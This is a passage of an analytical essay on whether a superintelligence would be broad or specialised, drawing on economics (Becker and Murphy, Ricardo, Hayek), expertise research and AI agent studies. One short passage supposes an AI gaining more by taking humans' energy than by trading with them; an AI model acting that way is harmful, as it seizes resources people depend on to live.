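Famous innovators have started later too. Jones found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did the work they are known for rose by six years over the twentieth century (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention*, 2011). They did not make up for the late start by producing more in later life, according to Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2005).

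Critics doubt that the burden of knowledge explains why research seems to yield less for the same effort. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* mentions rival explanations, such as wasteful scientific institutions and growing barriers between an idea and a finished product. These could well explain disappointing output, but they don't obviously explain why lone inventors stay in one field. The growth of teams is weaker evidence for Jones's theory, because cheaper communication could also have caused that growth.

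### Whether abler people are broader

The closest evidence on whether fast learners are broader, as one might expect given how long learning takes, is a disputed finding about mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but according to the psychologist Charles Spearman's "law of diminishing returns", proposed in 1927, this tendency is weaker among abler people. A very able person's skill with words would then be a poorer guide to their skill with shapes.

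Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found support for the law. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, had earlier objected that supporting studies tended to compare people with IQs below 78 with everyone else, using tests that did not separate test-takers well. Korneev (2021) simulated test scores with and without a real effect and found that a standard statistical method could not clearly tell them apart. Small quirks in how a test assigns scores could hide the effect or create a false one.

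Even if the law holds, it doesn't mean that more able people are good at fewer things. Someone who scores 125, 150 and 135 on three tests is more uneven than someone who scores 80, 82 and 84, but does better on all three. The tests also measure abilities such as vocabulary, not mastery of domains.

Some psychologists have argued that people in stable environments specialise in particular abilities. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025) reply in *Still spurious* that the statistical method produced this result. The psychologists had adjusted twins' scores for age, which is the same for both twins, and the adjustment created what looked like an effect of their shared environment. So the evidence from mental testing gives little reason to expect a far more intelligent mind to be broader or narrower than a human one.

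### Whether humans can already learn anything

DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues, much like Hassabis, that humans are already "universal learners" who could grasp any computable idea given enough time and motivation. Humans invented the idea of a universal computer, which nobody can teach to an ant. Some ideas are too large for human working memory (what a person can keep in mind at once), but pen and paper or a laptop can make up for that. In this view, a superintelligence would be like a very clever human with faster thought, better recall and a larger working memory, but would have no kind of thinking that humans lack.

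One commenter asked whether DragonGod's claim about universal learning holds for a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If universal learning begins at a threshold, its defenders should be able to say roughly where and why. If it comes in degrees, some mind could have more of it than the smartest human. This seems a good objection, and the discussion doesn't answer it adequately.

Even if the claim is true, it concerns only breadth of learning. Another commenter could do software engineering and linear algebra but knew almost nothing about chemistry, geology or law, and could work on only one task at a time. A defender of DragonGod's view conceded that a mind that could think about many things at once might differ enough to count as "qualitatively huge". So people are narrow mostly because they are short of time, memory, evidence and attention, and a superintelligence could have much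 more of some of these than of others.

### Time to learn

The time a faster mind would save depends on what learning a domain involves. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, draws on research into human experts, who have built up mental representations. These are patterns in memory that link the features of a situation to what will probably happen next and what to do about it. Experts mostly recognise the situation, while novices have to reason their way to an answer and often don't know which facts matter.

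Sotala gives the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was strangely quiet and hotter than a small fire should have made it. He ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. The better explanation for his decision is that he had a detailed sense of how kitchen fires behave and this one didn't fit, though he himself credited extrasensory perception.

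People build these representations by trying something, seeing what happens and correcting themselves. Sotala points out that they can do much of this without acting in the world. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and work out what they missed. A person can study this carefully only for short periods, but an AI with enough computing power could study everything it observes this way, and could study many games at once.

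Greater intelligence might also reduce the number of examples needed. Child prodigies reach adult professional standards with less practice than adults, and they tend to have exceptional working memories. Sotala expects these gains to stop at some level of intelligence, but sees no reason for that to be the human level, which depends on unrelated factors such as the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply.

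Copying would help even more in some cases. Every human surgeon needs a separate medical education, but a mind trained once in surgery could be copied a thousand times without further training. So for domains where the evidence is already recorded, time to learn is probably the easiest of these limits for a superintelligence to overcome.

### Memory

Storing a domain's books takes very little hardware. A book of plain text takes about a megabyte, so ten thousand books on each of a thousand domains would fit on a ten-terabyte drive. Expertise surely takes more space than books do, but even a thousand times as much data would fit in a large data centre.

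Working memory is harder to expand. Sotala warns that giving a simulated brain more RAM would not let it keep more in mind, because differences in working memory may come from how well a brain separates relevant from irrelevant information. Improving working memory might therefore require a better design.

Knowledge also goes out of date, so the time needed to keep up could limit a generalist even if it had enough storage. If a thousand domains each change by 5% a year, a mind has fifty domains' worth of new material to learn annually. At ten years per domain, a human would need 500 years of study each year. An emulation running ten thousand times faster would need only 18 days, but it could keep up with at most 20,000 domains, and only by doing nothing else. These figures are invented, and a mind that learned more efficiently could keep up with more domains.

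### Evidence from the domain

Practice works only with feedback, and some domains provide very little. Sotala cites a 1992 review in which James Shanteau listed professions whose experts perform well, including weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters, and professions whose experts perform badly, including parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it was right, while intelligence analysts may face a new kind of problem each time and never find out whether they were right.

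A more intelligent mind could do better in some of these domains by noticing clues that people miss. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. But if nobody records how decisions turned out, a faster mind will produce more guesses without learning which were good.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a broader argument along these lines. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed's subject is whether AI systems that automate AI research would soon become superintelligent in everything else. He thinks not, for four reasons:

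- Minds become good at what they practise.
- For most tasks, AI companies have text that describes the task but no record of anyone doing it.
- Learning more from each example is no help when there are no examples.
- Simulated practice is no substitute, because developers who can't compare the simulation with reality can't tell whether it teaches the right skill.

Reed concludes that AI will become superhuman in most domains only through use in those domains, at the pace of the outside world. Coding is an exception because programs are text, so the training data contain the work and not just descriptions of it. He compares today's training for most other work to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Even in coding, automatic grading can mislead. On one well-known benchmark, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed. Reed adds that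 some evidence, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product.

Reed's claim about missing data, which he admits is partly a guess, is probably too strong. A mind that has never negotiated a ceasefire has still read memoirs, transcripts and a great deal about what people want and fear, which is poor evidence but better than none. Reed also allows that an AI company could build its own factories and collect data there. In that case the company had lacked access to the domain, and more intelligence would only partly have made up for that.

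### Learning more from the same evidence

The usual reply to Reed is that a better mind would extract more from the available evidence, and that principles learned in one domain carry over to others. Both claims have some support. According to research that Sotala cites, children who already play one instrument learn a second one faster, partly because they can read music without thinking about it.

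Sotala also describes the "superforecasters", the best participants in a contest to predict world events. They had no special expertise in most of the subjects. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, they scored 0.25 in the first year, while the other participants scored 0.37. By the end of the second year, their score was 0.07. They reportedly also beat intelligence analysts who could read classified material, though the source for that claim is a newspaper column.

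The forecaster Bill Flack had to predict whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium. He started by finding out whether traces could survive for several years, then listed the ways polonium could have got there, including poisoning by different enemies and later contamination. This method would work in many domains. But Flack still needed facts about polonium, and he could get them quickly because chemists had already done the experiments.

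A crop trial shows the extent to which better inference can make up for missing experiments. If a new variety of wheat yields 5% more than the old one, and yields vary between plots with a standard deviation of 10%, a researcher needs 32 plots of each variety to make the real difference twice the standard error. No amount of thought will get the same confidence from four plots if the variation is unexplained. But if the researcher knows enough about soil and drainage to explain three quarters of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 5%, and eight plots of each are enough.

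Knowledge from other domains has reduced the evidence needed by a factor of four, but someone still has to grow the wheat in a trial. The trial would be unnecessary only if the researcher could predict the new variety's yield from its genes, and to trust that prediction they would need to have checked similar predictions against real harvests.

### A fast mind and a slow harvest

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would still have to wait six months for a wheat trial to finish, which it would experience as half a million years. To learn which wheat to grow in each of 100 regions, it would need 50 years if it ran the trials one after another, but only six months if it ran them all at once.

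Running the trials in parallel saves 49 and a half years, but no land, seed or labour, because the mind needs the same number of plots either way. All 100 trials also take place in the same season. If that season is wet everywhere, the mind will learn nothing about drought, whereas trials spread over five decades would have included some dry years.

Parallel trials are less useful when each trial depends on the result of the one before. For example, the best fertiliser may depend on which variety does best, the best planting date on the fertiliser, and so on for five rounds. The mind could avoid waiting by running the trials for every possible sequence of results at once, but it would need many more comparisons.

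| Plan | Calendar time | Comparisons in each region |
|---|---|---|
| One round, one region after another | 50 years | 1 |
| One round, all regions at once | 6 months | 1 |
| Five rounds, all regions at once | 2.5 years | 5 |
| Every possible sequence of five rounds at once | 6 months | 31 |

Running 20 rounds at once would take more than a million comparisons in each region, while running them in order would take 20 comparisons and ten years. A mind breeding wheat can't run the rounds at once, because each generation of seed has to grow before it can produce the next.

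More hardware for thinking would change little here. Copies of the mind could oversee the fields and share the results, so nobody would have to repeat a trial. But a hundred copies studying the same harvest still have only the evidence from that harvest. Principles could reduce the number of regions that need trials. If soil and climate explain most of the differences between regions, trials in 20 well-chosen regions might be enough to predict the results in the other 80, with a few more trials to check the predictions.

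During the six months the wheat takes to grow, the mind could run experiments in a thousand other domains. Waiting for evidence therefore sets a minimum time for mastering a domain but doesn't by itself limit how many domains a mind can master. The number is limited when domains compete for the same fields, laboratories or patients. This makes Reed's argument weaker support for the claim that the number of domains is limited, but it doesn't weaken his point that superhuman skill might arrive slowly.

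Sotala doubts that the need to interact with the world would slow an AI much. Mathematics and software security require little interaction, and the internet holds vast records of how people behave. He accepts that physics would probably require new experiments, but suggests that an AI could gain enough power from the domains quickest to master. He may be right, but the knowledge of an AI that took this route would be specialized, at least for a while.

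### Domains that stay unpredictable

In some domains, even unlimited evidence about the past would not be enough to predict far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* from chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Their conclusion applies to any mind that obeys the laws of physics, however much memory and computing power it has. For weather, the classic example, they put the useful range of detailed simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the location gave better predictions.

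Better measurements extend a forecast, but by less and less. If an error doubles every two days, a forecast stays useful for

T = 2 × log₂(L/e) days,

where e is the error in the first measurement and L is the largest error anyone can tolerate. Halving e adds two days. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 40. Eventually quantum uncertainty sets a minimum for e, and then no further improvement is possible.

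Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next April can still say how often it rains in April. A superintelligence might find regularities of this kind that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, but they acknowledge that it's still unknown how much chaos affects the brain as a whole.

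Sotala points out that the existence of limits on prediction doesn't show that humans are close to them. The superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. There may be plenty of room for improvement before chaos prevents further gains, and the amount probably varies a lot between domains.

Chaos limits how good any mind can become in a domain. In one respect this favours generalists, because a mind has less reason to keep studying that domain and more time for others. But forecasts of a chaotic system soon become inaccurate, so a mind that acts on them has to keep measuring the system. Chaos may therefore limit how many domains a mind can act in more than how many it can understand.

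### Attention while acting

A mind that has mastered a thousand domains still has to decide what to do in each of them, and limited attention restricts how much humans can consider when they decide. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein, which Sotala cites, found that people imagining how a situation will develop usually manage about three causes and six steps. Computer simulations already handle thousands of variables, though combining very different models in one simulation would take far more memory and computing power.

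Sotala suggests that an AI could also have several streams of attention. He starts from LIDA, a computer model of the human mind in which many small processes compete and the winners determine what the whole system attends to. In Sotala's variant, every group of processes that passes a threshold gets its own stream. An AI predicting whether Saudi Arabia will cut oil production could examine the country's finances in one stream and world demand in another. Both streams would add their results to a shared memory, while a main stream monitored their progress and divided resources between them.

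Human teams provide modest evidence that this would help. Forecasters in the contest scored 0.05 to 0.10 better in the first year when they worked in teams and shared information. Teammates had to read much of the same material separately and could share it only in writing, so streams with a common memory might gain more.

Extra hardware could add streams almost without limit if the domains were unrelated, but decisions in different domains often interact. Irrigating one region's wheat may use water that another region needs, so some choices have to go through the main stream. If those choices take 5% as much thought as the rest of the work in each domain, one main stream can serve only 20 fully occupied streams, and adding more would create a queue.

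Speeding up every stream equally doesn't change that ratio, but it lets the mind cover more domains when the outside world sets the pace, as it does with wheat. If each domain produces only enough work to occupy one human, a main stream a million times faster could serve 20 million domains. The mind would lose most of this advantage in a domain such as financial trading if its rivals were equally fast, because work would then arrive as quickly as it could think.

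## Why specialising pays, and whether it would pay a superintelligence

Even a mind that could master every domain might get more done by working in only a few. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) by crediting the division of labour with the greatest improvement in what workers could produce. He thought the size of the market was the main limit on how far labour could be divided. A full-time pin-maker, for example, needs more customers than a village can provide.

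The economists Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper that first appeared in 1992, argue that the cost of combining specialists' work is usually a tighter limit. Several factories made pins in Smith's England, and pins were cheap to ship. If only the size of the market had mattered, the factories should have merged and divided the work more finely. Presumably they stayed apart because a larger team has more ways to go wrong. Members shirk when their own share of the output shrinks, misunderstand each other, or hold out for more money because everyone else depends on their step. (Prices can lower these costs, a point that Becker and Murphy take from Friedrich Hayek.)

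### A model of the best team size

Becker and Murphy start with identical workers and one product that requires a whole range of tasks. A task is smaller than a domain, but the reasoning is the same for a team that divides up domains. Every task is essential, so total output is only as high as the output of the slowest one. A worker's output per hour at a task is proportional to

H^γ × (time spent learning that task)^θ,

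where H is general knowledge.

Each worker has one unit of time to divide between learning and working. More learning raises output per hour but leaves fewer hours, and the best compromise is to spend a fraction θ/(1+θ) of the time learning. A team of n people splits the range of tasks equally, so each member can give every one of their tasks n times as much attention as a lone worker could. Working time per task rises by a factor of n, and output per hour rises by n^θ because learning time has grown too. Dividing the total among n people cancels the factor of n but leaves n^θ. After coordination costs, each person's net output is

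y = A·H^γ·n^θ − C(n).

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of people in the team, each of whom covers 1/n of the tasks.
- H is the general knowledge that every member has, and γ measures how strongly it raises output.
- θ measures how strongly time spent learning a task raises output at it. If θ were zero, practice would be useless and so would specialising.
- A is a constant that includes the level of technology.
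- C(n) is the coordination cost per member, which rises with n.

Enlarging a team is worthwhile as long as it raises output per member by more than it raises the coordination cost. At the best size the two increases are equal, so θ·A·H^γ·n^(θ−1) = C′(n).

Suppose θ is 0.5, A·H^γ is 10, and each member bears a coordination cost of cn, with c = 0.5. The condition becomes 5/√n = 0.5, which gives n = 100. The table shows what happens if A·H^γ doubles or c halves.

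| A·H^γ | c | Best team size | Share of tasks per worker | Net output per person | Net output working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 1% | 50 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.25% | 200 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 400 | 0.25% | 100 | 9.75 |

The best team size grows with general knowledge, H, because H multiplies the gain from adding a member while coordination costs stay the same. In this model, workers therefore specialise more as general knowledge increases.

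Specialisation seems to have increased as knowledge grew. By Becker and Murphy's account, probably no more than 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the late twentieth. British civil engineers founded an institute in 1818, and mechanical, electrical and automobile engineers later formed their own societies. But Becker and Murphy mention in a footnote that American physicians are much more specialised than Canadian and western European ones, who presumably draw on the same medical knowledge, so knowledge can't be the only cause.

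Coordination costs explain some of the exceptions. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Specialists are more common for liver disease and cancer, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

The result also depends on Becker and Murphy's assumption that general knowledge, H, makes time spent learning a specific task more productive. If general knowledge instead replaced some of that learning, as when a physicist works out a piece of engineering from first principles, having more of it could lead workers to take on a wider range of tasks.

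### If skills can be copied

The factor n^θ comes entirely from the premise that each worker must spend their own limited time learning each skill. In the team of 100, everyone spends a third of their time learning, and nobody can pass on what they have learned. A superintelligence would have an enormous H, so under that premise the formula seems to imply either a very narrow mind or a vast team of very narrow ones.

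Suppose every mind can copy a skill once somebody has learned it. Each specialist in that team works two-thirds of the time and produces 100 units before losses to coordination. Working full-time with the same skill, each would produce 150. A lone mind with copies of all their skills could also do every task at that full-time rate.

| Arrangement | Gross output per mind | Coordination cost | Net output |
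|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 100 who each learn their own tasks | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Team of 100 with copied skills | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| One mind with copies of all the skills | 150 | 0.5 | 149.5 |

Becker and Murphy allow for this case. They write that if output per person doesn't depend on team size, "one-member 'teams' are efficient" as long as coordination costs rise as teams grow. Somebody still has to learn each skill the first time, and this initial learning matters to Eric Drexler's case for specialised AI, but with enough copies the effort per copy becomes negligible.

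Copying a chemist's mind produces more chemists, but it doesn't teach any of them contract law. To know both subjects, a mind has to copy the missing skill from another mind, or learn both before it is copied. The small language models in *KALAVAI* became worse at other domains when trained further on one, so present systems can't simply add skills one after another without loss.

Skills that consist of written instructions are easier to move. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) took three small teams of AI agents and gave each team's instructions to a single agent. For example, one team had separate agents to break a maths problem into steps, solve it and check the answer. The single agents used 54% fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process) and took about half as long. Their accuracy ranged from two percentage points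 below the teams' to four above.

This supports the one-member result only for teams like those tested, in which all the agents ran on the same model and shared the same history, so none knew anything the others could not have known. The coding test also checked only whether the programs had valid syntax, which is a low standard. Li notes that a single agent can't reproduce a team whose members have private information, different abilities or opposing aims, or need to make independent attempts.

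### Copies of John von Neumann

One participant in a LessWrong exchange had argued that brain-like algorithms on computer chips would make possible a civilisation of billions of John von Neumanns who could clone themselves instantly. Von Neumann was a mathematician who also made major contributions to physics, economics and computing. A critic replied that a group of identical von Neumanns would not be very useful until they had retrained for different jobs, since human groups owe much of their ability to specialisation.

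The defender thought that retraining would be quick. Von Neumann didn't know the database language SQL, which was invented after he died, but he would probably have become extremely good at it quickly. To build a chemical factory, he could make a dozen clones and have one spend a few months learning chemical engineering, another accounting, a third industrial automation, and so on. For a common skill like accounting, somebody would already be selling a trained copy.

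Despite this example, the defender suspected that one copy who studied all the subjects in turn would do better than the team. The critic thought that most of 1,000 von Neumanns should go into different subfields, and that retraining them would slow any transformation of society. The defender didn't feel strongly about the choice, and expected any delay to be a few years at most.

Both could be right at different times. Suppose the factory needs twelve subjects and each takes three months to learn. Twelve clones learning one subject each would be ready in three months, while one clone learning all twelve would need three years. Both plans use 36 months of computing, so specialising saves only time. Once the polymath is ready, however, it can be copied, and each copy can notice connections between subjects that the specialists would have to find by talking to each other.

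For a mind that learns a thousand times faster, the three years become about a day. Specialisation among its copies could then be a brief stage in each new project. It would last longer if the subjects were too large for one mind's memory or changed too fast for one mind to keep up.

### What copying leaves in place

Limited working memory would still favour some specialisation. Li also tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, could pick the right skill from a list. They were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200. Similar skills caused most of the difficulty. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18% to 30% when the list paired each of ten skills with a similar one.

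Newer models can probably manage longer lists, and organising them better helps at any length. Li's early results improved when the model chose a category first and then a skill within it. With ten options at each step, a mind could reach any of 1,000 skills in three choices. If each choice were right 99% of the time, it would find the right skill 97% of the time. This depends on clear categories, which are least likely for problems that nobody knows how to classify.

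Switching between domains also takes time, because a mind has to load different facts into working memory. If every switch takes a minute, a mind that switches after each minute of work loses half its time, while one that switches every hour loses less than 2%. So a generalist can avoid most of this loss by working in longer blocks, unless the problem requires it to switch often.

Of the gains from specialising, those from specialised hardware are the least affected by copying. A surgical robot would be bad at harvesting wheat, however skilled its controller. A chip designed for one kind of calculation may do it ten times as efficiently as a general-purpose chip. If the two cost the same to own and run, the specialised chip is worth having as long as it is busy at least a tenth of the time. But specialised hardware doesn't require specialised minds, since copies of the same generalist could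 control both a surgical robot and a combine harvester.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a related trade-off in human jobs. Giving several tasks to one worker avoids hand-offs between workers, but the firm then pays for skills that go unused while the worker does other tasks. If hand-offs cost nothing, the cheapest arrangement would be a separate job for every task. AI affects both sides of the trade-off by making hand-offs cheaper and reducing the skill and time that many tasks require.

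A mind that can copy skills has little reason to be narrow, because an unused skill takes up only some storage. It may also have little reason to be broad, because passing work to another copy might take almost no resources. If keeping skills and passing on work both took no resources, this trade-off would no longer favour specialists or generalists, and the choice would depend on memory, hardware or something else.

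### Teams of identical minds

Some benefits of teams don't depend on how long it takes to learn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that teams of specialised language models can outperform a generalist. Its reasons for using several agents include that they can work in parallel and check each other's results. But a hundred identical generalists could do both, though copies of the same mind will tend to miss the same errors.

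Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model firms around this weakness of copies. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on the two skills, which penalises a weakness in either. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and so has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the mixed team. Adding copies of the AI wouldn't raise its average, because every copy would score 4.

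An AI that scored above 9 on both skills would no longer need the humans to raise its competence, but its skills might still be uneven at a much higher level. Copies of a mind that scored 900 at coding and 100 at writing would have a competence of 180, while a mixture of those copies and others with the opposite scores would reach 500. A superintelligence with such a gap would have a reason to train different versions of itself, unless it could fix the weakness directly.

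In this model, the best team size is 1.75/(1 − q) − 1, where q is the members' average ability to coordinate. A q of 0.75 gives a team of six, and a q of 0.95 gives 34. If q is above 1, output per member keeps rising as the team grows, so one giant AI firm takes over if the market is large enough. Imas and colleagues think that copies of an AI might reach this level because they share an objective and could pass on their complete working state, whereas people have to summarise what they know.

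This is very different from the one-member teams that follow from Becker and Murphy's formula when skills can be copied. Both models let coordination improve, but Imas and colleagues assume that dividing up work makes AI copies more productive, as it does humans, and don't derive that gain from learning time. If the gain comes mostly from practice, copying removes it and the giant firm has no advantage over separate minds. If it comes from hardware, limited memory or shared discoveries, some of it would remain.

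Today's AI teams are far from perfectly coordinated. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on tasks that required step-by-step planning. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) quotes estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published results for the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. He estimates that four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one to reach the same score, and that sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents shared the work equally and ran at the same time, four would finish in half the time and sixteen in a quarter. Teams of copies can therefore be worth the extra tokens when speed matters, even if every member has the same skills.

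### Why better communication can broaden jobs

In Becker and Murphy's formula, easier communication leads workers to specialise more, because it makes large teams easier to coordinate. Dessein and Santos (2003), in *The Demand for Coordination*, found that easier communication often has the opposite effect. They wanted to explain why many firms had been giving employees broader jobs while computers were making communication easier.

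In their model, each task has to suit its local circumstances and also fit with every other task. They give the example of Kodak, where separate groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time. The groups made improvements without telling each other, and the finished parts usually didn't fit together.

A firm can prevent this by making everyone follow the original plan. Workers can then be extremely specialised, as on an assembly line, and hardly need to talk. Alternatively, the firm can let workers adapt to what they find, which requires either good communication or giving related tasks to the same person. When communication is poor, adapting is too risky, so the firm chooses a rigid plan and narrow jobs. As communication improves, the firm allows more adaptation. Because some messages still fail, it also gives each worker a larger group of related tasks, which that worker can coordinate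 without messages.

The effect reverses when communication becomes nearly perfect. The published version of the model, *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006), includes an example with twelve tasks. Its formulas give these results:

| Chance that a message gets through | Best number of tasks per worker | How much of a local change the worker adapts to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 21% |
| 30% | 3 | 32% |
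| 50% | 4 | 43% |
| 80% | 3 | 63% |
| 90% | 2 | 75% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

Copies that shared their full working state would be in the bottom row, where every worker has a single task. But this result depends on the model's assumption that narrow workers are more productive, and copying undermines that assumption. If a mind lost nothing by taking on more tasks, one mind should do all twelve unless communication was perfect, in which case the number of tasks per mind would make no difference.

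Dessein and Santos mention a human case similar to copying skills. IBM Credit used to have several specialists work on each deal, including one who checked credit and one who set the price. It then replaced them with a single generalist, using a computer system that provided the data and tools the specialists would have used. This worked because one person could easily do each task with the system's help.

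Scarce attention also limits how much of an organisation can adapt at once. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) argue in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* that the best organisation under this limit coordinates only a few tasks through communication and has the rest follow a plan. A superintelligence with one main stream of attention might do the same, adapting in a few domains and handling the others by routine.

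### Comparative advantage

So far the minds have differed in ability only because of what they learned. Even a mind that is better than another at everything may have a reason to leave some work to the weaker one. The economist David Ricardo first set out this principle, called comparative advantage, in 1817.

Suppose a human expert can solve one problem in protein chemistry or draft one contract in an hour, while a superintelligence can solve 1,000 problems or draft two contracts in the same time.

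| | Chemistry problems per hour | Contracts per hour | Chemistry given up for each contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 problem |
| Superintelligence | 1,000 | 2 | 500 problems |

If the superintelligence drafts the two contracts it needs, it spends an hour in which it could have solved 1,000 problems. It could instead give the human 100 solved problems for each contract. Solving those 200 problems takes 12 minutes, which leaves 48 minutes for other work. The human gets 200 solutions for two hours of drafting, and could have solved only two problems in that time. Both are better off at any exchange rate between one and 500 solved problems per contract.

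An article on Econlib describes the same arrangement among Lancashire weavers in the 1800s. The master could wind bobbins faster than the apprentice, but only the master could keep the loom running at the pace the merchant demanded, so the apprentice wound the bobbins. In Hanson's and Jones's accounts, people specialise because they can't learn everything, but comparative advantage gives even a mind that has learned everything a reason to specialise in what it does. *What Will Remain for People to Do* applies this to the whole economy, where machines that are better than people at every task would not necessarily do them all.

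The example leaves out the time it takes to work with the human and the risk of mistakes. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person, and would make fewer mistakes. In the example, the superintelligence needs 30 minutes to draft a contract and six minutes to earn what it pays the human for one. The trade saves it 24 minutes per contract, so if instructing the human and checking the draft take longer than that, it should do the work itself. Poor work can also do harm that outweighs the savings, as when a patient chooses a cheaper but less reliable surgeon.

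The trade also depends on each side keeping its own resources. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs five joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the human trades one video for two hamburgers. But the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the human uses for one, so it would gain far more by taking the energy. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that Ricardo's law didn't guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived. The law compares trading with not trading, and doesn't show that a weaker partner's work is worth more than the land and energy that support that partner.

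### Copying instead of trading

A superior mind might not need a trading partner, because it could run a copy of itself to draft contracts while the original does chemistry. But the trade-off remains, because the copy could be doing chemistry too. As long as chemistry is the best use of extra computing power, each contract drafted means 500 fewer chemistry problems solved, however many copies there are.

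Copying changes the outcome when hardware becomes so plentiful that additional copies have no valuable chemistry left to do. An extra hour of a copy's time is then worth only what it costs to run the copy for that hour. If that is one dollar, a contract costs 50 cents, and a human who charges more will get no work. Comparative advantage still holds, but the human can earn at most 50 cents an hour, which may not be enough to live on.

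The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, expects a bottleneck such as chip manufacturing to keep AI scarce enough for humans to find well-paid work. Econlib also predicts that compute will stay scarce, partly because transistors can only get so small. However, it describes a model by Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate human skills, so cheaper computing would lower wages.

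Economic history supports two expectations about how scarce copies of a superintelligence would be. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* explains that population growth has not made human labour worthless in the long run, because people find new productive things to do. Manufactured goods, however, tend to become cheaper as factories make more of them. Artificial general intelligence would be both a worker and a manufactured good. If new uses for copies appear faster than new hardware, each copy should concentrate on the most valuable work, and trading with weaker minds could remain worthwhile. If hardware grows faster, the superintelligence can do nearly everything itself.

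Imas and colleagues find that some human specialists keep their jobs in small markets when AI first becomes better than every human at both skills and at coordination. They don't consider what happens to human employment as AI improves beyond that point.

Identical copies have no comparative advantage over each other, so they don't need to find out who should do what. *From Grind to Grasp* considers a group in which each worker suits exactly one role. With ten workers and ten roles, only one of the 3,628,800 possible assignments is right, whereas any assignment of identical copies works equally well.

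Differences would appear once the copies started work. Becker and Murphy think that people get most of their comparative advantages from specialising and few from birth, and this would be even more true of copies. A copy that has just read a 400-page file on a licence dispute can draft the next letter sooner than the others, at least until it shares what it remembers.

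## Knowledge that no single mind holds

A copy that has read a 400-page file can pass its memory to the others, but much useful knowledge isn't in any file. A farmer knows that one corner of a field drains badly, and a warehouse clerk knows that a customer has just cancelled an order. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on facts like these and that no single mind can have them all. If he was right, a superintelligence that had mastered every domain would still depend on what other minds know.

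Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was answering economists who thought that a central board with enough information could plan an economy. His argument runs as follows:

- Some useful knowledge consists of general rules, as in science. Well-chosen experts could hold the best of it, though somebody would have to choose them.
- Other useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. Almost everyone has some that nobody else has.
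- These circumstances keep changing, and economic problems arise only because of change.
- Statistics can't convey them to a planner, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details.
- The people on the spot should therefore make the decisions that depend on them.

One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers (cargo ships with no fixed route) that would otherwise sail half empty. A mind could master shipping and still not know that a steamer leaving Lisbon on Thursday has room for forty crates. It would have to learn shipping only once but would need new facts like this every day.

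### What a price conveys

People on the spot also need to know something about everyone else's circumstances, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and people use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those, and so on through the economy. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although perhaps only a handful know what happened.

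Tin users can tell from the price that tin has become scarcer and by how much, but not why, where or who is affected. Hayek considered this an advantage, since users have less to learn, but sometimes the cause matters. If the price rose from $20 to $25 per kilogram, a manufacturer that uses 100,000 kilograms a year would pay an extra $500,000 a year. It could avoid this by spending $1 million on new machines, which is worthwhile if the price stays high for more than two years. The manufacturer would therefore like to know whether a mine has run out or its workers are on strike.

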